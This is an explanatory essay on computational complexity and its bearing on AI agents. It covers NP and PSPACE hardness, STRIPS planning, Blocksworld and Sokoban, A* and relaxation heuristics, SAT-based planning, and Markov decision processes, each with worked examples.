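# Planning, causal, sequential and strategic reasoning as computationally hard problems, and what this means for AI agents

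## What does it mean for a problem to be computationally hard?

Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. It grew out of work in the 1930s by Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and Kurt Gödel on which problems a mechanical procedure can solve at all. Aaronson (2011) recounts in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that, as computers spread from the 1960s on, solvability came to seem not quite the right question. Almost every problem people wanted to solve could be solved in principle, but the time it took varied enormously.

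The theory is relevant to any agent that acts in the world, whether a person, a warehouse robot or a program built on a language model. It has to find plans, choose under uncertainty, work out what causes what, and anticipate other agents. In their general form, all four tasks are hard in the theory's sense, which is narrower than the everyday sense and easy to misunderstand.

### Problems, instances and growth

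In this theory, a problem is a general question with blanks in it. The traveling salesman problem, for example, is the question "Given a list of places, the distances between them and a length limit, is there a round trip through all the places that stays within the limit?" Filling in the blanks with particular places, distances and a limit gives an instance of the problem. The input length, usually written n, is the number of symbols needed to write the instance down. Running time is measured in elementary steps because a faster machine shortens each step but doesn't change the number of steps.

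An algorithm can take very different times on two inputs of the same length. Theorists therefore define its running time at length n as the largest number of steps it needs on any input of that length, which is called the worst case.

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) uses a salad bar to show how quickly the work a problem requires can grow with its size. Picking every ingredient that tastes good on its own means checking each one once, so twice as many ingredients take twice as long. But good ingredients can clash, such as sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple, and a diner who wants the best combination may have to consider every possible salad. Thirty ingredients make 1,073,741,823 possible salads, which would take about 34 years to taste at one a second. A diner who could judge a billion salads a second would need 13 days for 50 ingredients and about 37 years for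 60. (Stenseke's text gives 37 billion years for 60 ingredients, which is the figure for one salad a second.) Each added ingredient doubles the work, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more ingredients in the same time.

Theorists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length, such as n² or n³. Aaronson points out that this definition counts an algorithm taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps as efficient but not one taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps, even though the second would be faster on any input anyone will ever see. Theorists keep the definition partly because it is convenient. Whether a problem is tractable hardly ever depends on the details of the machine, and a polynomial-time program that calls another polynomial-time program still runs in polynomial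 time. They also keep it because problems with polynomial-time algorithms have mostly turned out to be solvable in practice, while other problems mostly have not.

A better algorithm can save a great deal of work and still take exponential time. Comparing all tours of 20 cities means checking up to 20!, or about 2.4 quintillion, orderings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes a method that Richard Bellman published in 1962, which stores the best answers to smaller subproblems and needs on the order of 2ⁿn² steps for n cities. For 20 cities that is about 420 million steps, which a modern computer can handle easily, but for 60 cities it is about 4 sextillion.

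### Finding a solution and checking one

The standard example of a hard problem is 3-SAT. An instance consists of yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions. Each condition joins three literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. The question is whether the variables can be set so that every condition is true.

Suppose a host is deciding which of Ann, Ben and Cleo to invite to dinner, under three conditions:

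1. Ann comes, or Ben comes, or Cleo comes.
2. Ann stays away, or Ben comes, or Cleo stays away.
3. Ann comes, or Ben stays away, or Cleo stays away.

If the host leaves Cleo out, conditions 2 and 3 hold whether or not Ann and Ben are invited. Condition 1 then requires Ann or Ben, so inviting Ann satisfies all three. Each condition excludes a different one of the eight possible guest lists, so five lists work. There are eight different conditions of this kind on three guests, and imposing all eight would exclude every list.

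With 300 guests and 1,000 conditions, checking a proposed guest list means looking at no more than 3,000 literals. There are 2³⁰⁰ possible lists, a number with 91 digits, though finding a suitable one doesn't require trying them all. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) discusses algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic released in October 2026. Their running time for n variables is 2 raised to a power of the order of n · log log n / √(log n). For long inputs this is far less than 2ⁿ, but it still grows faster than every polynomial.

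The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. For 3-SAT the evidence is the guest list; for the traveling salesman it is the tour. When the answer is no, there may be no such evidence. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* illustrates the difference. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units, which anyone with the data could check by adding up the distances. Researchers did not establish that no shorter trip existed until fourteen months later, after the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on a single computer.

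### Reduction and completeness

A reduction is a fast translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through the classic example, which turns 3-SAT into a network problem called Independent Set. In Independent Set, one is given some points, lines between some pairs of them and a number k, and must decide whether it is possible to pick k points with no line between any two. The dinner conditions can be translated as follows.

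1. For each condition, draw three points, label them with its three literals, and join them in a triangle. Three conditions give nine points.
2. Draw a line between any two points in different triangles whose labels contradict each other, such as "Ann comes" and "Ann stays away".
3. Set k to the number of conditions, here three.

Any three unconnected points must include exactly one from each triangle, so picking them means choosing, for each condition, a literal that will make it true. The lines from step 2 prevent contradictory choices. For example, we can pick "Ann comes" from the first triangle, "Cleo stays away" from the second and "Ann comes" from the third. This gives a guest list that meets all the conditions, whether or not Ben comes. Conversely, every guest list that meets all the conditions gives three unconnected points. So the dinner problem has a solution exactly when the network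 problem has one.

The translation is quick, since it draws only three points per condition. A fast algorithm for Independent Set would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly too, once the 3-SAT problem had been translated. So Independent Set is at least as hard as 3-SAT. To show that a new problem is hard, one translates a problem already believed to be hard *into* it. A common mistake is to translate the new problem into 3-SAT, which would show only that the new problem is no harder than 3-SAT.

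A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved that NP has complete problems. Every problem in NP has a procedure for checking evidence, and they showed how to encode a run of that procedure as a logical formula that some assignment makes true exactly when acceptable evidence exists. After that, a problem in NP could be proved complete by reducing a known complete problem to it. In the blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow puts the number of these mutually reducible problems in the tens of thousands. His example is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A fast algorithm for that would yield fast algorithms for 3-SAT, the traveling salesman problem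 and all the others.

### The ladder of classes

P is the class of yes-or-no problems solvable in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether every applicant can be given a different job when each is qualified for only some of the jobs. The number of possible pairings grows very rapidly, as the number of tours does, but a good algorithm doesn't have to check them all.

NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. It contains every problem in P, along with 3-SAT, planning delivery rounds and solving large Sudoku grids. As of December 2026, it was still unknown whether NP is larger than P.

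PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding whether Black can force a win from a given position in Go on an n × n board, when play ends after n² rounds. A single winning line of play doesn't settle this, because White may reply differently. Black needs a move after which Black can answer every White reply with another such move, and so on until the game ends in a win for Black. A computer can explore the tree of possible moves one line at a time and erase each line before starting the next, so it needs little memory, but the search takes a vast amount of time.

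EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in exponential time, meaning that the number of steps is at most 2 raised to a fixed power of the input length. Chess on an n × n board is in EXPTIME when no rule limits the length of the game. A game can then pass through exponentially many positions, but a computer can still determine the outcome by listing all positions and working backwards from the finished games, marking each position as won, lost or neither.

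NEXP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, so it is to EXPTIME what NP is to P. For example, the problem might be to decide whether a square floor a billion tiles wide can be covered using a handful of tile patterns, given a rule about which patterns may lie side by side. This description fits on a slip of paper. A completed floor would prove that the floor can be covered, but checking it would mean inspecting a quintillion tiles.

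Each of these classes contains the one before it. Some classes far apart in this order have been proven to differ, such as P and EXPTIME, but others may turn out to be equal.

Some tasks do not fit a ladder of yes-or-no questions. #P (pronounced "sharp P") is the class of counting problems that go with NP: the question is how many guest lists satisfy the host. Counting can be much harder than finding. Make a table A with a row for each applicant, a column for each vacancy, and a 1 wherever the applicant is qualified. The number of complete pairings is then the permanent of the table:

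PERM(A) = Σ over all pairings σ of a₁,σ(1) × a₂,σ(2) × … × aₙ,σ(n)

Each product is 1 if everyone in that pairing is qualified and 0 otherwise, so the permanent counts the ways to give everyone a job. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow recalls Leslie Valiant's proof that computing the permanent is #P-complete even when the table holds only zeros and ones. Counting the ways is therefore as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP, even though deciding whether there is at least one is easy. Counting matters to an agent because probabilities are in effect weighted counts of possible outcomes.

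PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. These problems are like looking for a dead end in a building of one-way doors, where each room has at most one door in and one door out. A visitor starts in a room that has only a door out. The building is finite and the route can't loop back, so it must end in a room with no door out. Following the route may take the visitor through exponentially many rooms, and the task is to find a dead end without walking there. Finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own, belongs to this class.

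Undecidable problems are harder than all of these, because no algorithm can solve them however much time it has. Turing's example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Suppose some algorithm always answered correctly. A programmer could then write a program that runs this algorithm on the program's own text, then loops forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "loops". Either answer about this program would be wrong, so no such algorithm exists.

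### Short descriptions of large worlds

Running time depends on the length of the input, and the same task can have a long or short input. Finding a route on a road map is easy because the map lists every junction and road, and standard methods take time roughly proportional to the size of that list.

An agent rarely has such a list. A household robot might represent its situation by 30 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the door is open, whether the cup is on the table and whether the battery is charged. Each combination of answers is one state of its world, so there are 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 states. A compact description, which lists only the facts and what each action changes, fits on a page or two. Getting from the present state to a desired one is still route-finding, but on a map with more than a billion junctions that nobody has drawn. A thirty-first fact would add one line to the description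 and double the size of the map. The road-map method is still fast for the number of states it handles, but its running time grows very quickly with the length of the description.

Likewise, if the input to the salad bar problem were a table listing the taste of every combination, picking the best salad would take a single pass down the table, which is linear in the table's size. If the input is only the 30 ingredients and a short rule for how tastes combine, the same pass through every combination takes time exponential in the number of ingredients.

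Some problems with short descriptions can still be solved quickly. Sixty binary digits can express a number larger than the age of the universe in seconds, so finding a factor by trying every smaller number is impractical even for numbers that fit on one line. But Euclid's algorithm can determine whether two such numbers have a common factor using at most about five divisions per decimal digit, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It exploits the structure of numbers instead of testing each candidate. To show that a compactly described task is hard, one has to show that no such shortcut works for all its instances, and researchers usually argue this with reductions.

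### Why no single case is hard

Complexity theory assigns difficulty to a problem with infinitely many instances, not to any single instance. Whether White can force a win in ordinary chess, on 64 squares, has one correct answer. A one-line program that prints this answer solves the problem instantly, even if nobody knows which answer it should print. Chess can be hard in this sense only when it is generalized to n × n boards, where n can grow without limit. The Swedish tour was also a single instance, so solving it did not make the traveling salesman problem any easier.

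If P and NP differ, no algorithm for an NP-complete problem is both correct and fast on every instance. Any program for such a problem will run too long on some inputs, get some of them wrong, or accept only a restricted kind. A hardness result does not imply that a particular instance will be difficult, or at what size instances become difficult, and many large instances of NP-complete problems are easy.

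## Why is finding a plan hard, and how do planners cope?

Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. In classical planning, the simplest version, the agent knows the starting situation completely, every action has exactly one possible result, and nothing changes unless the agent changes it. The household robot in the previous section faces this problem when it looks for a route on a map of states that can be exponentially larger than the description of the task.

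### The STRIPS form

Researchers usually write classical planning problems in a form named after STRIPS, a planning system that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, defines an instance by four things:

- a list of facts, each of which is true or false in any given state;
- a list of actions, each with preconditions (facts that must be true or false beforehand), facts that it adds (makes true) and facts that it deletes (makes false);
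- the initial state;
- the goal, which lists facts that must be true or false at the end.

Any fact that an action neither adds nor deletes stays as it was.

In Bylander's three-block example, block C sits on A, while A and B stand on the table. The goal is to stack A on B and B on C, moving one block at a time. Moving C from A to the table has two preconditions, "C is on A" and "nothing is on C". The action adds "C is on the table" and "nothing is on A", and deletes "C is on A". The shortest plan is to move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B.

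Written out this way, three blocks need 12 facts and 18 actions, and b blocks need b² + b facts and b³ − b² actions. These are tedious to type by hand, so most planning programs read PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) describes its two files. A domain file contains general actions with blanks, such as "drive truck x from city y to city z", and a task file lists the actual trucks and cities, the initial state and the goal. The planning program fills in the blanks, which can produce a huge number of actions. An action with ten blanks and 100 objects to choose from has 100¹⁰ versions. According to *The Complexity of Planning Problems With Simple Causal Graphs* (2011), deciding whether a plan exists is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory, when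 measured against the length of the PDDL text. Bylander's results concern descriptions in which the blanks are already filled in.

### Why plan existence is PSPACE-complete

Bylander proved that deciding whether a STRIPS instance has a plan is PSPACE-complete. This means that a polynomial amount of memory is enough to decide it, and that every other problem in PSPACE reduces to it.

The first argument starts from a bound on the length of plans. With n facts there are 2ⁿ states. If a plan passes through the same state twice, everything between the two visits is a detour that the agent can skip. So if there is any plan, there is one with fewer than 2ⁿ steps. That may still be far too long to store, but a program can find out whether such a plan exists without storing it:

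1. To test whether state T is reachable from state S in at most 8 steps, go through all possible states M, one at a time, as candidates for the halfway point.
2. For each M, test whether M is reachable from S in at most 4 steps. Then erase the working and test whether T is reachable from M in at most 4 steps.
3. Carry out each of these tests in the same way, with 2 steps and then with 1. A one-step test only has to check whether the two states are equal or some action leads from one to the other.

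With 60 facts, the program starts from 2⁶⁰ steps and halves that number 60 times. At each level it stores a few states of 60 bits each, so it needs about two kilobytes of memory. An ordinary search that marked every state it visited would need up to 144 petabytes, even at one bit per state. But each halving multiplies the work by twice the number of states, so in the worst case the number of one-step tests has more than 1,100 digits. This makes the procedure impractical for planning, though it is useful for proving a bound on memory.

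For the second argument, Helmert and Röger (2025), in *Planning and Optimization*, give a compact version of Bylander's reduction. It starts from a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with a strip of cells, a head that stands at one cell, and a table of rules. A typical rule might be "in mode 3, on reading 0, write 1, move right and switch to mode 5". The planning task has one fact for each mode, one for each position of the head, and one for each symbol that each cell could contain. Every rule becomes one action per cell. For cell 17, the example turns into this action:

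- Preconditions: the machine is in mode 3, the head is at cell 17, and cell 17 contains 0.
- Deletes: all three of these facts.
- Adds: the machine is in mode 5, the head is at cell 18, and cell 17 contains 1.

The initial state describes the machine's input, and the goal is for the machine to reach its accepting mode. A machine with 50 rules and 1,000 cells translates into about 50,000 actions, so the translation is short. Carrying out a plan simulates running the machine, so a plan exists exactly when the machine accepts. A fast planner could therefore quickly solve every problem in PSPACE, including the Go problem described earlier.

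In the tasks this translation produces, the planner never has a choice, because at most one action is possible in any state it can reach. The tasks are still hard because the machine may run for exponentially many steps, and no general shortcut is known for finding out how the run ends. Bylander also points out that the result doesn't depend on how a planner works or how it stores its actions. It therefore applies equally to a language model that writes out plans.

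Planning is hard even when the actions are simple. Bylander proved that it stays PSPACE-complete when every action has at most two preconditions and two effects, by splitting each step of the machine into three smaller ones. With one precondition and one effect, planning is at least NP-hard, but its exact difficulty was still open when Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*. They used a SAT solver, a program that searches for assignments satisfying a logical formula, to find how long the shortest plan can get. The maximum was 29 actions with five facts and 39 with six, compared with 31 and 63 for a route through every state. If shortest plans in this version always stay polynomially long, the problem is in NP, but nobody has proved that they do.

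### A plan with a quadrillion steps

A planning problem with a short description can require a long plan. Bäckström and Jonsson (2014), in *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations*, show this with a counter built from n facts and n actions. The facts are like a row of lights that all start off, and the goal is to have them all on. Action aᵢ turns on light i, counting from the right, and turns off all the lights to its right. It can be used only when light i is off and all the lights to its right are on.

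With three lights, the states run as follows, with 1 for on:

000 → 001 → 010 → 011 → 100 → 101 → 110 → 111

The plan is a₁, a₂, a₁, a₃, a₁, a₂, a₁. Each action adds one to a binary number, and only one action is possible in each state, so this is the only plan. For n lights, the plan takes 2ⁿ − 1 steps. Fifty lights need about 1.1 quadrillion steps, which would take a machine roughly 36 years at a million steps a second.

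This plan can be described briefly, even though it takes so long to carry out. Let P₁ be the action a₁, and let each later Pₖ be "do Pₖ₋₁, then aₖ, then Pₖ₋₁ again". Then P₅₀ is the whole plan, in 50 lines. Bäckström and Jonsson showed that some long plans probably have no short description in any notation that lets an agent read off the actions efficiently. Deciding whether a plan exists can also be much easier than writing it out. *The Complexity of Planning Problems With Simple Causal Graphs* discusses a class of tasks, called 3S, for which the existence of a plan can be decided in polynomial time, but no polynomial-time algorithm can always produce the plan step by step.

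### What makes planning easier or harder

Few agents have any use for a plan with a quadrillion steps, so suppose we only count plans whose length stays below some fixed polynomial in the length of the problem's description. Deciding whether such a plan exists is then in NP, because a computer can check a plan quickly by following it from the initial state.

Bylander proved that planning is still NP-complete when actions never delete anything, and the dinner party from the previous section shows how. "Invite Ann" requires "Ann is left out" to be false and adds "Ann is invited". "Leave Ann out" requires "Ann is invited" to be false and adds "Ann is left out". The other guests have the same pair of actions. Further actions tick off the host's conditions. For example, once "Ann is invited" is true, an action can add "condition 1 is met". The goal is to meet all the conditions, and one plan is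 to invite Ann, leave Cleo out and tick off the three conditions. Since facts never become false again, a plan never needs more steps than there are facts. These tasks are hard because the agent has to choose whom to invite and can't take back an invitation.

Satisficing planning accepts any valid plan, while optimal planning requires one with the lowest cost. For STRIPS in general, this distinction doesn't change the complexity class. Helmert and Röger show that deciding whether a plan with cost at most K exists is also PSPACE-complete. In particular domains, however, the distinction can make a great difference.

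Blocksworld, the general version of the three-block puzzle, is the standard example. Finding a plan is easy if it doesn't have to be the shortest. *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1992) gives two methods. The first puts every block on the table and then builds the required stacks from the bottom up, which takes at most two moves per block. The second, which is better, moves a block straight to its final position whenever possible and puts a block on the table only when no such move is available. Its plans are never more than twice as long as the shortest plan, because every block that is out of place has to move at least once and the method never moves it more than twice.

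Finding a shortest plan in a blocks puzzle is NP-hard. Suppose block A sits on C, block D sits on E, and the goal is to have A on E and D on C. Neither A nor D can go directly to its destination because the other is in the way, so one of them has to go to the table first, which adds a move. Gupta and Nau call this a deadlock. A large puzzle can contain many overlapping deadlocks, and moving a single block to the table may resolve several at once, so the hard part is choosing the smallest set of blocks to move aside.

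This was a surprise because researchers had used Blocksworld mainly to study a different difficulty, in which achieving one subgoal undoes another. The famous example is the three-block puzzle, known as Sussman's anomaly. If the agent first puts A on B, it has to take A off again to move B onto C. If it first puts B on C, it buries A under both. Yet the puzzle contains no deadlock, and Gupta and Nau's simple method solves it in the minimum of three moves.

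Other domains resemble Blocksworld in this respect. *New Complexity Results for Classical Planning Benchmarks* covers five domains that researchers use to test planners, involving trucks, aircraft, planetary rovers and satellites. In all five, a program can find some plan in polynomial time by dealing with one subgoal after another, but deciding whether there is a plan within a given length is NP-hard.

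In Sokoban, finding any plan at all is hard. A warehouse keeper pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that deciding whether a position is solvable is PSPACE-complete when the board can have any size. Blocksworld has no such dead ends because the planner can always take a stack apart.

Planning becomes undecidable in general if facts can include quantities with no upper limit, such as an amount of money, as Malte Helmert proved in 2002. *Planning over Integers* (Gnad, Helmert and colleagues, 2023) showed that two numeric variables and one variable with finitely many values are enough to make it undecidable. The proof uses number games like the one in the Collatz conjecture, which repeatedly halves a whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Starting from 7, the sequence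 climbs to 52 and reaches 1 after 16 steps. John Conway proved in 1987 that for some games of this type, no algorithm can decide for every starting number whether the sequence ever reaches 1.

A planning task can play such a game using actions that only add or subtract fixed amounts. To halve x, for instance, an action repeatedly takes 2 from x and adds 1 to a second variable. The goal is x = 1, so an algorithm that always decided whether a plan exists would also decide whether the game reaches 1. The argument that limited plans to 2ⁿ steps does not apply here, because there are infinitely many states. The boundary between decidable and undecidable tasks is quite sharp. Helal and Lakemeyer (2025), in *Simple Numeric Planning with Two Variables is Decidable*, proved that an algorithm does exist for simple numeric tasks with two numeric variables and nothing else.

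### A* search

No known method is fast on every planning task, so practical planners may return a suboptimal plan, fail to find a plan that exists, or run out of time or memory.

A* (pronounced "A star") is the standard method for finding a shortest route through a graph, and planners run it on the graph of states. It keeps a list of states it has reached but not yet examined. For each one, it adds the distance travelled so far to an estimate of the distance remaining, and it next examines the state with the lowest total. The rule that supplies the estimate is called a heuristic.

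Suppose a van has to get from a depot to a school. The roads are depot–mill (3 km), depot–bridge (4 km), mill–school (9 km), bridge–church (3 km) and church–school (3 km). The heuristic is the straight-line distance to the school, which is 5 km from the mill, 5 km from the bridge and 3 km from the church.

| Step | Place examined | List afterwards (distance so far + estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | depot | mill 3 + 5 = 8; bridge 4 + 5 = 9 |
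| 2 | mill | bridge 9; school 12 + 0 = 12 |
| 3 | bridge | church 7 + 3 = 10; school 12 |
| 4 | church | school 10 + 0 = 10 |
| 5 | school | finished: depot, bridge, church, school, 10 km |

After step 2, A* has found a 12 km route to the school, but it keeps searching because a route over the bridge might be shorter. It stops only when the school has the lowest total on the list. Straight lines are never longer than roads, so at that point no unfinished route can be shorter than 10 km. This guarantee holds for any heuristic that never overestimates. If the estimate for the bridge were 9 km instead of 5, the school would reach the top of the list at 12 km, and A* would return the longer route.

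Finding an optimal plan takes time and memory. A* stores every state it reaches, and on a hard task it may fill the computer's memory before it finds any plan. Many planners therefore multiply the heuristic's estimates by a weight. With a weight of 2, the totals after step 1 become 13 for the mill and 14 for the bridge, and after step 2 the school has the lowest total, 12. The search ends earlier but returns the longer route. That route can't be more than twice as long as the shortest one, provided the original heuristic never overestimates.

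### Ignoring deleted facts

On a road map, the straight-line distance gives an estimate of how far away the goal is, but a list of facts and actions has no such built-in measure. Planners most often get their estimates from the delete relaxation, a simplified copy of the task in which actions add facts but never delete any.

A truck in Paris, for example, has to fetch a parcel from London. The real plan has four actions: drive to London, load the parcel, drive back and unload it. In the relaxed task, driving to London adds "the truck is in London" without deleting "the truck is in Paris". The truck is then in both cities, so it needs no return trip and three actions are enough. Every real plan also works in the relaxed task, provided no action requires a fact to be false. Planners can meet this condition by adding an opposite for a fact, such as "the door is closed" for "the door is open".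 The shortest relaxed plan is then never longer than the shortest real one, so its length would be a suitable heuristic for A*.

Finding the shortest relaxed plan is itself NP-hard, but Bylander showed that finding *some* relaxed plan is easier. A program can apply every possible action, add the new facts, and repeat until the goal appears or nothing new turns up. This takes polynomial time because each round adds at least one fact. Satisficing planners compute a relaxed plan this way and use its length as their estimate. The estimate is sometimes too high, so these planners can't guarantee an optimal plan.

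If the goal can't be reached from a state even when deletions are ignored, the real task has no plan from there either, so the planner can safely discard that state. In Sokoban, this test detects a box stuck in a corner away from its target, since the keeper would have to stand inside a wall to push it out.

The test misses other dead ends. Suppose the keeper has pushed two boxes against a long wall with only one target square beside it. The boxes can slide along the wall but never leave it, so the puzzle can no longer be solved. In the relaxed task, however, the target square stays "empty" after the first box arrives, so the second box can go there too, and the estimate might be only a few pushes. The user of a planner that follows this estimate may see only that the program keeps running. The planner may be trying one arrangement after another of all the other boxes, each apparently close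 to the goal, before it returns to the push that caused the trouble.

### Translation to SAT

Another approach sets a limit on the number of steps, called the horizon, and turns the question "Is there a plan of this length?" into a logical formula. The formula has a yes-or-no variable for each fact at each moment and for each action at each step. Its conditions describe the initial state and the goal. They also require every chosen action to have its preconditions met and its effects carried out, allow only one action at a time, and rule out changes that no action caused. A SAT solver then looks for yes-or-no values that satisfy all the conditions, and the actions marked "yes" are the plan.

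For the three-block puzzle with a horizon of three steps, this gives 12 facts at each of four moments and 18 actions at each of three steps, or 102 variables. The planner tries a horizon of one step, then two, then three. Only the third formula has a solution, which proves that three moves is the minimum.

If the formula for one horizon has no solution, there is no plan of that length, but there may be a longer one. For an unsolvable task, the planner keeps trying longer horizons until it reaches a proven upper limit on the length of a shortest plan. Without special knowledge of the task, that limit is 2ⁿ − 1 steps for a task with n facts. With 30 facts, the last formula would have more than a billion layers. Users therefore stop the planner earlier, and they can't tell whether the task has no plan or only a long one. A cleverer encoding would not remove this problem in general. As Helmert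 and Röger note, there is no polynomial translation of planning into any problem in NP, such as SAT, unless NP and PSPACE are equal.

### Dividing the task into subgoals

A planner can also achieve the parts of the goal one after another, which reduces search but can make the plan longer. For example, a truck might have to take ten parcels from the city where it starts to another city. Delivering them one at a time takes 39 actions, because the truck has to load, drive and unload ten times and drive back nine times. Loading all ten parcels first would take only 21 actions.

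Achieving subgoals one at a time can cause worse problems when actions are irreversible. In Sokoban, pushing the first box onto its target may block the only corridor to the other targets. A planner that never reconsiders a finished subgoal will then report failure on a solvable task.

In hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, people write methods for breaking a large task into smaller ones, such as "to deliver a parcel, fetch it, drive to the address and unload it". Good methods keep the planner from searching most of the useless possibilities, but the planner can only produce plans that fit the methods, even if other plans would work.

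Hierarchy doesn't reduce the worst-case difficulty. *I Always Told My Mom That Order Is Overrated* (Lauer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three versions of HTN planning. In the general version, deciding whether a plan exists is undecidable, since a task can break down into further copies of itself without limit. If the methods put all their subtasks in a fixed order, the problem is in EXPTIME. Lauer and colleagues proved that if the methods impose no order, it drops to PSPACE, the same class as STRIPS.

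### How far this gets in practice

Modern planners combine several of these techniques. As a baseline for testing language models, Corrêa and colleagues ran three of the best satisficing planners on 360 new tasks from eight domains. Each planner had half an hour and eight gigabytes of memory per task. LAMA solved 204 tasks, DecStar 227 and Scorpion Maidu 234. The planners usually needed only seconds for the tasks they solved.

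The results varied widely between domains. All three planners solved all 45 tasks in Miconic, a domain about carrying passengers in a lift. In Sokoban, they each solved between 17 and 22 of the 45 tasks.

They solved only 26 to 29 of the 45 Blocksworld tasks, which had up to 477 blocks, even though finding some plan in Blocksworld takes polynomial time. A short program that put every block on the table and then built the stacks could have solved all 45. A general planner isn't given that method, only the list of facts and actions, so it has to rely on its heuristic to guide it to a plan that may be more than a thousand steps long.

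## Why do chance and hidden information make decisions harder?

Classical planning assumes that every action has only one possible result and that the agent always knows what situation it is in. Both assumptions fail for a robot whose gripper sometimes slips and whose camera can't see behind doors. A fixed list of actions may go wrong at the first slip, so the robot needs a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for each situation it may face.

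### Markov decision processes

The standard model of decisions with chance outcomes is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for taking each action in each state, and the probability of each next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and the chosen action, not on earlier events. The agent always knows which state it is in, and it tries to get the largest total reward on average. If the process has no fixed end, the model usually keeps the total finite by multiplying each reward by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, once for each step of delay.

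Suppose a workshop has one machine. In good condition it earns $10 a day, but each day's work has a 50% chance of leaving it worn. A worn machine earns $5 a day and stays worn until the owner spends a day repairing it, which earns nothing. Let γ be 0.9. Should the owner repair a worn machine or keep running it?

The value V(s) of a state s is the best average total the agent can achieve from there. Values satisfy an equation named after Richard Bellman:

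V(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

R(s, a) is the immediate reward, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. V appears on both sides, so the equation doesn't give the values directly. Value iteration finds them by starting with V = 0 everywhere and repeatedly computing the right-hand side from the latest values.

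| Round | Good machine | Worn machine, run it | Worn machine, repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 16.75 | 9.50 | 9.00 |
| 3 | 21.81 | 13.55 | 15.08 |
| 4 | 26.60 | 18.57 | 19.63 |
| Limit | 68.97 | 60.86 | 62.07 |

Each round gives the best average total with that many days left. In round 2, running the worn machine is worth 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.50 and repairing it is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.00, so running it is better when the workshop closes in two days. Repairing it is better with three or more days left. Every round removes at least a tenth of the remaining error, so after 100 rounds the values are correct to within a cent.

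Each round of value iteration uses every entry in the table of probabilities once, and if γ is very close to 1, a great many rounds may be needed. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* points out that linear programming, a general method for optimizing under linear constraints, can instead find the best policy for many kinds of MDP in polynomial time. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that the problem is complete for P. Chance alone therefore doesn't make decisions intractable, as long as the input lists every state.

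### Chance with a compact description

The household robot's description lists facts instead of states. As facts are added, the table grows even faster than the number of states, because it has an entry for every pair of states.

| Facts | States | Table entries for each action |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1 million |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 1.1 trillion |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | about 1.2 quintillion |

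Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk report in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* that, for compact descriptions, deciding whether a policy reaches the goal with at least a given probability is EXPTIME-complete. Without chance, the same kind of planning is PSPACE-complete. The memory-saving procedure for classical planning looked for a single state halfway along the plan. When outcomes are random, the agent could be in any of a billion states at the halfway point, and a good policy needs an action for each. The problem is back in PSPACE if the agent has to finish within a polynomial number of steps.

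Chance also makes plans harder to check. In a sand castle example from Littman and colleagues, digging a moat works half the time, and building the castle works with probability 1/2 behind a moat and 1/4 without one. Digging once and then building succeeds with probability 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 3/8. Trying to build twice without a moat is better, succeeding with probability 1 − (3/4)² = 7/16. A two-step plan like these can unfold in only a few ways, but a 30-step plan with two outcomes per step can unfold in more than a billion. Littman and colleagues proved that evaluating even a fixed list of actions is, roughly speaking, as hard as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT instance.

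### Hidden states and beliefs

In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent doesn't see the state. After each action it receives an observation, such as a sensor reading, whose probability depends on the state. The best it can do is to keep a belief state, which assigns a probability to every state the world might be in. If the agent's belief is b and it takes action a and observes o, its new belief is

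b′(s′) = Σ b(s) P(o, s′ | s, a) / P(o | b, a)

The sum runs over the states s where the agent might have been, and P(o, s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′ and observing o. Dividing by P(o | b, a), the overall probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

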